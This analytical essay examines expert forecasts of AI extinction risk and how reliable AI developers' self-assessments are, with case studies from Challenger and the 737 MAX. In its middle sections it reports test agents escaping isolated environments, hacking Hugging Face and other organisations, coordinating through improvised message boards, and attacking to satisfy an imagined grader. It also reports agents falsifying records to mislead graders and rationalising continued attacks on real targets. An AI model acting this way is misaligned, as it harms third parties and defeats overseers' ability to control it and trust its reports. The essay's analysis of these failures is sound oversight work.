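Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of progress. The 2024 respondents gave an even chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so a 56-year gap is hard to explain. The definitions differ a little, but many respondents had probably not thought hard about at least one of the questions. If they were that unsure about progress in their own field, their figures for extinction can only be rough.

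A 10 per cent response rate also leaves room for bias. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes some kinds of bias less likely, but worried people within each group may still have been keener to answer than others. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case of self-selection. People who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question, and their median estimate before the event was about 50 per cent.

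Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that framing a question around extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. Another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio mentions, gives this some support. When respondents named their main concern in their own words, only 3 per cent chose existential risk. This is compatible with the 10 per cent median, because a person may think a disaster possible and still worry more about something more likely. Among the AI Impacts respondents, for example, 83 per cent saw substantial or extreme cause for concern over the next 30 years in AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

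They also disagreed about what to do. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. Opinion may have shifted since. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that almost 40 per cent wanted to slow the most powerful models and another 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt. However, the sample was small and the question was different from the one in the earlier survey.

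Experts who predict an AI "catastrophe" can seem to agree with Hubinger when they don't, because the word can cover much less than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted a loss of over $100 billion as catastrophic. In it, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to turn catastrophic within five years if the world carried on as usual. If those 18 risks were independent, at least one catastrophe would be more than 85 per cent likely. They overlap heavily, so the combined chance would be lower, and it would still be almost no evidence about the chance of extinction.

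### Do industry and academic researchers differ?

The AI Impacts survey is poorly suited to comparing people inside frontier companies with everyone else. Its authors think it probably under-represents researchers at those companies, which have been publishing less at the conferences they drew their sample from.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), from the American non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed a more mixed group and found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. However, the panel's median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of AI companies did. The leaders may know more, or they may believe in their own products, but working in industry doesn't by itself seem to produce their views.

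AI experts are more hopeful about AI than the public, although many of them also see a serious chance of disaster. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 56 per cent of AI experts, but only 17 per cent of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The experts may understand the benefits better, but they have also chosen AI as a career.

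### Experts against practised forecasters

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared experts with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. Participants forecast several dangers to humanity and exchanged arguments before giving their final answers.

| Forecast | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
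| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |

The superforecasters thought extinction about one-eighth as likely as the experts did, but some accounts of the tournament, such as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, give only the experts' figure. Many of the experts had made a career of studying AI and its dangers, which people who think the dangers are small seldom do.

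In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts for some of the tournament's shorter-term questions, whose answers were by then known. The two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. The experts did better on AI, though neither group did well. Participants had given probabilities for how well AI would do on three standard tests by mid-2025, and for whether it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then. On average, the experts had given the actual results a probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. For the gold medal alone, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

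Knowledge of the field helped people forecast what AI would be able to do. That doesn't mean the experts were right about the risk of extinction. Faster progress leaves less time to make models safe, which supports a higher estimate of that risk, but a model's winning a mathematics medal doesn't show whether it would try to harm anyone or could succeed.

The institute's newer panel seems to be making the same mistake about progress. *Introducing LEAP* says that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would outperform any software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks. (A reader who checked the full report thought this misdescribed the question, so the figure needs care.) In 2026 the institute wrote that recent results on standard tests suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. By then the experts and superforecasters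 largely agreed about when artificial general intelligence (AI able to match top professionals at any mainly non-physical job) would arrive. Assuming it arrives this century, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for the methods behind today's AI models. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, which suggests that building it is not enough to settle the question.

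Hinton said in December 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within 30 years. He argues that less intelligent beings very rarely control more intelligent ones, and that gaining more control would help an AI achieve almost any goal. Earlier that year he had said that his own estimate was above 50 per cent, but that he gave a lower figure because others whose judgment he respected were less worried. His public figure is therefore already a kind of average, so anyone who counts it alongside his colleagues' figures is partly counting theirs twice.

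LeCun has called extinction by AI less likely than extinction by an asteroid. He thinks language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text and understand little of the physical world. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, and thinks people have that wish because they evolved as social animals. He argues that the engineers who design future systems can give them goals and limits that keep them under control.

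Bengio shares Hinton's fear of AI that pursues its own goals, and puts more weight on how little anyone knows. He thinks it is reckless to build such a system if nobody can show that it would be safe. He also worries about who would control it. According to Mediafax, he calls the race between the United States and China a fight for dominance and wants to slow work on the most advanced systems. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which Bengio chaired, states that its authors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

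The three understand equally well how a neural network learns. They disagree about whether engineers will be able to control a machine smarter than themselves, which no one has tried to do. LeCun's claim about language models is easier to test, and METR's finding at Anthropic counts somewhat against it because these models now seem to be speeding up research. But his argument about the wish to dominate could be right even if language models surpassed us.

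### Why do experts disagree?

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views to test whether they disagreed because they hadn't listened to each other. The worried participants, all experts, gave a median chance of 20 per cent that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. They read each other's arguments and looked for events in the near future that would change their minds, but neither side moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether METR would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself and survive without human help, but the answer was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

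The two sides were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the worried participants put it at 40 per cent. The sceptics therefore accepted that AI could become dangerous. Part of the disagreement was about how quickly this could happen, and whether people would have time to notice and correct their mistakes. There were only 22 participants, so the exact figures matter less than the overall pattern.

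Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, published in 2025. They fell roughly into two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all benefit from power and self-preservation, which underlies Hinton's argument. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. Ignorance may make some experts complacent, but the survey can't show that, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The sceptics in the institute's study remained unconvinced after spending weeks on the arguments.

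### Is building AI the right expertise?

Emily Bender complains that journalists treat the industry's staff as experts and put its critics in a "sceptics box". Her complaint is also about what counts as expertise. People who train language models learn how to make them predict text better and follow instructions. The models' effects on schools, jobs or elections depend on people and institutions, which other scholars have spent their careers studying. If reporters call one side "experts" and the other "sceptics", readers may conclude that the critics merely refuse to accept what the experts know.

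She is right about effects on society. Her objection also applies to the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents qualified by publishing technical papers. The objection is less convincing for claims about how a model behaved in a test, because the people who ran the test usually know most about it. An extinction forecast combines claims about models with claims about society, so reporters should ask which part the speaker has studied.

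Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story that the industry has imposed. Scott Alexander points out that experts without company ties are worried too, which counts against Ball's claim, though some of those experts could have picked up the idea from the companies.

### What a probability of extinction can mean

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to giving odds of extinction without evidence. In The Guardian's check, she called a claim such as Hubinger's unscientific because nobody can confirm or refute it. She said such a figure needs supporting evidence, including concrete examples of what a superintelligent AI would do. A source familiar with Anthropic's thinking admitted to the newspaper that the exact odds are probably unknown. Khlaaf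 told Scripps News that scientific claims must be testable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". She does worry about specific uses of AI, such as running nuclear systems, where she thinks engineers can and should assess the danger rigorously.

To illustrate her point, suppose one person gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade and another gives 0.1 per cent, and you find them equally credible. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If humanity survives the decade, your confidence in the first person should fall from 50 per cent to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999), or about 47 per cent, because the first person gave survival a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.999. You would have learned almost nothing about who was right.

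Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly he expects human extinction given what he knows. It can't be a frequency, like an insurer's figure that 2 per cent of drivers crash each year, because there is only one human species and it hasn't gone extinct. People often give probabilities of this kind for single events. A doctor may give a patient a 30 per cent chance of surviving a new operation, and an investor may give a start-up one chance in five.

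We can sometimes check a forecaster's probabilities by looking at many forecasts together. If a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance to each of a hundred events, about ten should happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's resolved questions allow this check for predictions about AI's abilities. But a forecaster with a good record on test scores or elections may not be good at predicting extinction, on which they have never had any feedback.

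Khlaaf is therefore right that 10 per cent is not a measurement, and the figure is no more exact than "unlikely, but far too likely to ignore". Averaging 1,580 guesses does not produce a measurement either. Grace and her colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth", though they thought them "one important piece of the puzzle" (Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*).

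Her objection also applies to people who say the risk is zero, since they can't prove their number either. A government deciding whether to limit AI has to act on some view of the danger, even if it never states a figure. A stated probability at least lets others check whether the speaker is consistent. For example, someone who claims to believe in a 10 per cent chance of extinction but wouldn't accept even a short delay to reduce it should explain why.

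A risk estimate is more useful when the researcher shows how they reached it. Suppose a researcher gives a 50 per cent chance that AI able to overpower humanity will exist within ten years, a 40 per cent chance that such an AI would have harmful goals, and a 50 per cent chance that every safeguard would then fail. Multiplying these gives 10 per cent. Outsiders still couldn't test the total, but they could argue about each part with the people who know most about it. Security specialists could examine the safeguards, and alignment researchers could say what evidence they have about goals. The researcher could also say in advance which test results would lower the second figure to 20 per cent, a claim Khlaaf could check.

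## How accurate have the companies' assessments of their own models been?

A company's assessment of a particular model can turn out right or wrong within months, whereas nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to act on it. These assessments usually cover both what the model can do and whether the company has it under control. The record of 2026 suggests that developers were fairly good at judging ability and much worse at judging control. Several discovered that models they thought they had sealed off for testing had been breaking into other people's computers.

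### From threshold to system card

A self-assessment starts with the company's safety framework, which lists the abilities that require stronger safeguards. Under its framework, OpenAI rates a model's ability in a field such as biology or hacking "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. Staff then test the model, often with its usual safeguards switched off to see the most it can do. Someone decides whether the results cross a threshold, and the company then publishes the system card.

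Anthropic wrote the thresholds itself, and a word like "severe" leaves room for argument. It also decides which tests to run and how hard to push the model, and readers depend on it to describe them correctly. Six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected the description of one test. The card had given a limit of a million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), but the model had no limit. This matters because a model that fails under a tight limit may just have run out of tokens, while failure without a limit probably means the task was beyond its ability.

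A company can judge a new model's risk by comparing it with an earlier model. Anthropic wrote in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable model on general release. It had already judged Fable 5 to pose "very low alignment risk", meaning that the model was very unlikely to do serious harm by acting against its makers' intentions. Because it found "no new concerning alignment properties" in Opus 5, Anthropic saw little reason for extra worry.

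That is a sensible way to save effort, but any mistake about Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5. The risk can evidently also rise from one model to the next without the label changing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 again reports "very low alignment risk", "though higher than for previous Sonnet models".

Anthropic also has to decide which safeguards to apply for which customers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company releases its strongest models in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is the same model with a different level of protection.

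On 24 July, the date on the Opus 5 card, Anthropic identified three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations during tests. One of those models was Mythos 5, the twin of Fable 5, which Anthropic had used as its benchmark. Anthropic had rated Fable 5 before it knew about Mythos 5's part in the breaches. This doesn't prove the "very low" rating wrong. Anthropic blamed the breaches mainly on how the tests were set up, and the models customers use have protections the tested ones lacked.

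### The alarms

OpenAI's best-known early warning was about GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. At first it released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It then released larger versions one at a time and watched how people used them. In November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, it released the full model, and no disaster followed.

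In March 2025 OpenAI published a new account of its approach to safety. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused it of "rewriting history" about GPT-2. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the account subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI could not know in February 2019 how people would use GPT-2, so a harmless outcome doesn't show that it was wrong to be careful. The precaution also had a fairly small downside, which was mostly a nine-month wait for other researchers.

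In 2025 companies began to release models while warning that they might be dangerous. Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 that May, although it had not established that the model needed them. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. No biological attack involving either model has come to light, which could mean either that the safeguards worked or that they weren't needed.

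OpenAI's warning about hacking was easier to check, and it correctly anticipated how its models' abilities would develop. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first model it had treated that way at launch, and again called this a precaution. Five months later, newer OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face.

Some outsiders were quicker than OpenAI to conclude that its models had reached the next level in cybersecurity, Critical. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported in late July that AI safety experts thought the attack showed this. OpenAI said on 26 August that its Astra models "may have" Critical capabilities. It gave GPT-6 Astra the rating on 1 September and started to roll the model out two days later. The experts had the easier job because they were judging models that had just carried out a real attack, while OpenAI had to judge a new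 model from tests. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards but does not forbid a release, so giving the rating had smaller consequences for the company than the word "Critical" suggests.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, in what it called a "highly isolated environment" (OpenAI, 2026). Agents running on those models reached the internet and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped them and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

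OpenAI and the state of California disagree about who first noticed the activity. OpenAI said in July that its own security team had discovered it. The company's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), dates the alert to 19 July and says that OpenAI then notified Hugging Face. California sued the company in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. No court has tested this allegation. But even on OpenAI's dates, the alert came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

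People at OpenAI had seen signs much earlier. In late May an internal team observed an agent exchanging messages on an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI's security team treated it as an ordinary security problem. The people leading that response didn't understand why the messages mattered. They closed the gaps they knew about and let the tests resume. On 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the affected system, agents were back online and had a new message board. The attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

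OpenAI had evidence that its isolation was failing about six weeks before the attack, but the people who decided whether to continue either didn't have that evidence or didn't understand what it meant. The company has conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In a large company, one team can have the crucial information while another approves the next test in good faith. Critics often overlook this when they ask what a developer knew, because they treat the company as one person.

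OpenAI also used automated monitors to read the reasoning that its models write out as they work, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had already studied the attack when it made the estimate and knew what to look for.

A better test came on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, when an agent got out of its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state says that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. In August OpenAI had said staff should pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if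 they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. It isn't clear whether this alert was one of the most severe.

### One testing company, four developers

OpenAI's announcement in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest cases dated from April. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

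Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and it believed this was true. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an Israeli company that helped run the tests. Irregular was also testing models for OpenAI, Google and Meta. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular attributed breaches at all four companies to the same problem and said it had told the developers in late July.

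| Developer | What its models reached | How it came to light | When the developer disclosed it | Belief that proved wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, in July | Hugging Face detected the attack; OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July | 21 July | The barriers around the test would hold |
| Anthropic | Three organisations, from April | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement | 30 July | The test machines had no internet access |
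| Meta | A third-party service | Irregular informed the developers in late July | By August | The test was cut off from the internet |
| Google | Three companies' systems, in May | Irregular informed the developers in late July | 18 September | The test was cut off from the internet |

Anthropic says it informed Irregular of its findings on 27 July. If that is how Irregular learned of the problem, OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face indirectly led to the discovery of the breaches in Irregular's tests. Anthropic admits that it could have reviewed its test records more thoroughly before then.

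Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he called the fix "actually very straightforward". Constantin reasonably concludes that what looked like four companies losing control of four models was largely one supplier's mistake. The episode still reflects poorly on the companies' self-assessments, because each company believed something about its test that someone could have checked in advance. Anthropic admits that careful checks of the connections would have helped to reveal the problem. OpenAI's mistake in the Hugging Face case was at first easier to excuse, since its barriers existed and failed in ways it hadn't foreseen, but it had received a warning in May.

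The setup was only part of the problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, but carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged by this sequence, but acknowledges that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

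### How many more cases?

The known number of incidents kept rising. On 28 July OpenAI said it was finding "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's exposed login details on outside services. By late September it had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). OpenAI at first understood the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had turned to forbidden methods because their tasks were hard. In September it still considered the attack the most severe case it had found, as it had claimed early on.

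In November California said that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed to the public and more than outside researchers had discovered. IBTimes UK gives the number made public as 27, and points out that a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. The fact that an honest search turns up more cases over time can't explain why a company would tell investigators about 80 and the public about 27, though some of the undisclosed cases may have been minor. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major developer faces.

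Some of the organisations affected were governments. OpenAI learned in August that its agents had got into a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government in September. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the state alleges unauthorised access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, which may refer to the same case. The Australian government couldn't protect people's records or warn them until OpenAI told it about the access, though a delay of some weeks may be understandable while engineers work out what happened.

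More incidents followed after the summer's became public. In October, AI agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and impersonated its staff. The agents were taking part in a safety test involving an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events and says that the agents accessed no private data.

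### Where outsiders checked the same models

Outsiders have rarely been able to check a developer's account of its own incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, work on its premises for six days. They examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

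METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) agrees with OpenAI's August account on most of the important facts. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. Both accounts attribute much of the trouble to test problems that the agents could not solve. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and that these made up 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed during the attack. METR adds that many agents had unintentionally been given impossible problems.

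OpenAI and METR at first disagreed about why the agents had attacked. OpenAI said in July that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, and Hugging Face's investigators thought so too. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic marking worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but they wrongly believed that the marker would also check their method. By August OpenAI was giving a similar explanation, though it still called looking for solutions online a main cause.

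According to METR, the agents kept attacking a real company after they had the answers, to satisfy a check that didn't exist. Hiding the answers better might have solved the problem if the agents had only been trying to get them. OpenAI's first explanation, made within days, was therefore wrong or at least incomplete on a point that matters for prevention, and outside researchers helped correct it.

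OpenAI chose the dates that the outside reviewers examined, and these did not include late May. METR also did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or confirm the claims in OpenAI's own report. There is therefore an outside assessment of how the agents behaved in July, but not of whether OpenAI should have acted sooner.

The evidence was not entirely reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. The changes were small, but developers and outside evaluators both depend on such records to find out what a model did, and some of the agents were trying to mislead the person or system that would grade their work.

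Company and outside findings have matched more closely on how well the models can hack. OpenAI cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, as showing that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain complex attacks over many steps. It said the Hugging Face attack implied that this was also true in the real world. The institute also found that Mythos could break into only small, weakly defended systems on its own. That fits Anthropic's report that its models had used basic techniques and found no complex flaws. OpenAI chose which outside result to quote, so its example is weaker evidence than a full comparison would be. Still, neither case shows any sign that the companies were hiding their models' hacking ability.

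Outsiders had also warned about control before July. METR's report on frontier risks, published in May, covered 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some of these incidents, agents escaped from test environments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models for the report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. California calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". That may be too strong for an attack by 700 cooperating agents, but by May the developers had good reason to expect that some agents would try to escape.

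### Marking their own work

Companies increasingly use AI models to assess AI models, because no human team could read all the records. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings in its index of research automation. In September the company said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

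A model may overrate itself or a close relative, but a constant bias of this kind can't explain the rise. Suppose the rating model had misclassified 10 per cent of the projects led by people as led by Claude. The index would have shown about 10 per cent in February, when people led nearly everything, but it showed less than 1 per cent. So if Anthropic used the same method in both months, the error must have been small in February and would have had to grow a great deal to produce the August figure.

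It might have grown, because Claude may have written far more of the record of Anthropic's research by August, and a rating model that reads Claude's account of a project may accept Claude's view of who led it. METR ran into something similar when it used AI to analyse the Hugging Face records. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the analysis was often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning and was "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Anthropic could test for this by having people rate a random sample of projects from both months without seeing the model's ratings.

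"Led" can also be defined in different ways. An engineer who chooses the question, rejects two bad plans and approves the third might reasonably say she led the project. METR's rough estimate that AI development at Anthropic had doubled in speed supports the direction of the index, but it can't confirm the 26 per cent, because it doesn't measure who led the work.

OpenAI has measured its safeguards in a similar way. After the Hugging Face attack, it built a test of how often a model tries to break into the systems around it. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. This suggests that customers faced much less danger than the July tests might imply. But OpenAI designed the test after the attack to measure behaviour it had just seen, and it expects that future incidents may not resemble this one.

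### What the record leaves out

Known failures are a poor guide to how many there have been. Anthropic's breaches went unnoticed for up to three months, and the company found them only because it searched on a very large scale. If its staff had read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs chosen at random, they would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding any of the six bad ones. They would probably have found nothing, and could honestly have reported that. Even the full July review either missed or did not cover a fourth case, which Anthropic revealed in September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

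A company that searches harder for failures will tend to look worse. Anthropic and OpenAI have published more about their failures than a developer that has never searched its records, so a reader who only counted incidents would judge that developer the safest. Counts are more informative when a company also says how many runs it searched and how, as Anthropic did in July.

The record is biased against alarms too. If a company rates a model High, adds filters and nothing bad happens, the filters may have prevented an attack or there may have been no attack to prevent. Outsiders can't tell which, and critics can call the rating hype in either case. GPT-2 is a rare alarm that we can partly check, because OpenAI eventually released the full model. Companies are unlikely to repeat that experiment with a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but other developers may do so by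 releasing comparable models. OpenAI expects outside models, including open-source ones, to match the hacking ability of its July models soon, and anyone who downloads an open-source model can usually remove its safeguards.

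## What happened when other fields judged their own risks?

AI developers have been assessing powerful models for only a few years, and outsiders can't yet check most of their warnings. People in other fields have judged the risks of their own work for much longer, and in some cases we now know whether they were right. NASA, Boeing and drug companies were assessing products they wanted to use or sell, while the physicists who built the atomic bomb and the biologists who first spliced genes were warning about their own research.

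### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch because a seal in one of its booster rockets had failed. All seven people on board died. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

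NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011, and lost two shuttles. If the risk was the same on every flight, the chance of losing at least two was about 39 per cent by the engineers' estimate and about one in a million by the managers'.

But the engineers didn't all agree. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
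|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Rocketdyne's engineers knew the engines as well as anyone, yet their estimate of the failure risk was about 30 times lower than that of NASA's engineers at Marshall. If they were too optimistic about their own product, their technical knowledge didn't prevent it. NASA never lost a Shuttle to its main engines, so the consultant's figure may have been too high, though NASA also kept improving the engines.

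Feynman also found that NASA had gradually relaxed its standards. Hot gas had eroded the booster seals on earlier flights. Officials noted that the erosion was only a third as deep as it would have to be for a seal to fail, and called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that the engineers didn't understand something. Aviation regulators also counted a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a completely broken blade, and so treated cracks as a maintenance problem instead of a safety problem. Feynman blamed the launch schedule. He wrote that when engineers couldn't meet the original criteria in time, people altered the criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments".

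AI companies have done similar things. OpenAI treated its agents' outage in July 2026 as an ordinary security problem. Anthropic narrowed a security standard just as it took effect, although it did so openly.

At NASA, engineers and contractors had the evidence, but the managers who could overrule them needed flights and funding to continue. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. Their own managers reversed the advice after NASA objected. Feynman suggested that NASA's managers may have expressed confidence to assure the government of success and keep the money coming, or may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

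NASA did better with the Shuttle's software. A separate group took "an adversary attitude" to the programmers and tested their work as if it were a customer. It treated any error it found as very serious, and had found only about six. The group worked for the same agency under the same budget, which suggests that self-assessment can work when some staff have the job of finding faults.

The comparison with AI is weakest on numbers. The Shuttle's range safety officer could count 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25, and then argue about how much less often a mature rocket would fail. Nobody has a similar record for human extinction, though developers can count how often their models break out of tests, as Anthropic did in July 2026. The public statements also differ. NASA's managers said that the Shuttle was extremely safe, whereas the heads of AI companies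 have warned of catastrophe. Challenger is therefore a better precedent for a system card that rates a model's risk "very low" than for the extinction statement of 2023.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike NASA, which could fly the Shuttle without a regulator's permission, Boeing needed Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approval to sell its 737 MAX. American law lets the FAA delegate much of the work of certifying an aircraft to the manufacturer's employees, as it did with the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

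Congressional investigators blamed both Boeing and the FAA for the 737 MAX crashes. Their 245-page report attributed the crashes to a series of errors (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's press release, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), listed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". According to AirInsight's (2020) summary of the findings, people inside Boeing had raised concerns about MCAS, but the company dismissed them or dealt with them inadequately. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* adds that Boeing withheld crucial information from the FAA and hid the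 existence of MCAS from pilots.

Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", but the committee found that the engineers had made mistakes too and did not put all the blame on managers. Boeing had most of the information and stood to gain from quick approval. In Feynman's account of the Shuttle, the FAA had the stricter rules. Three decades later, the FAA could still refuse approval, but it relied on Boeing for the facts and for much of the work, and it did not notice that it needed to refuse.

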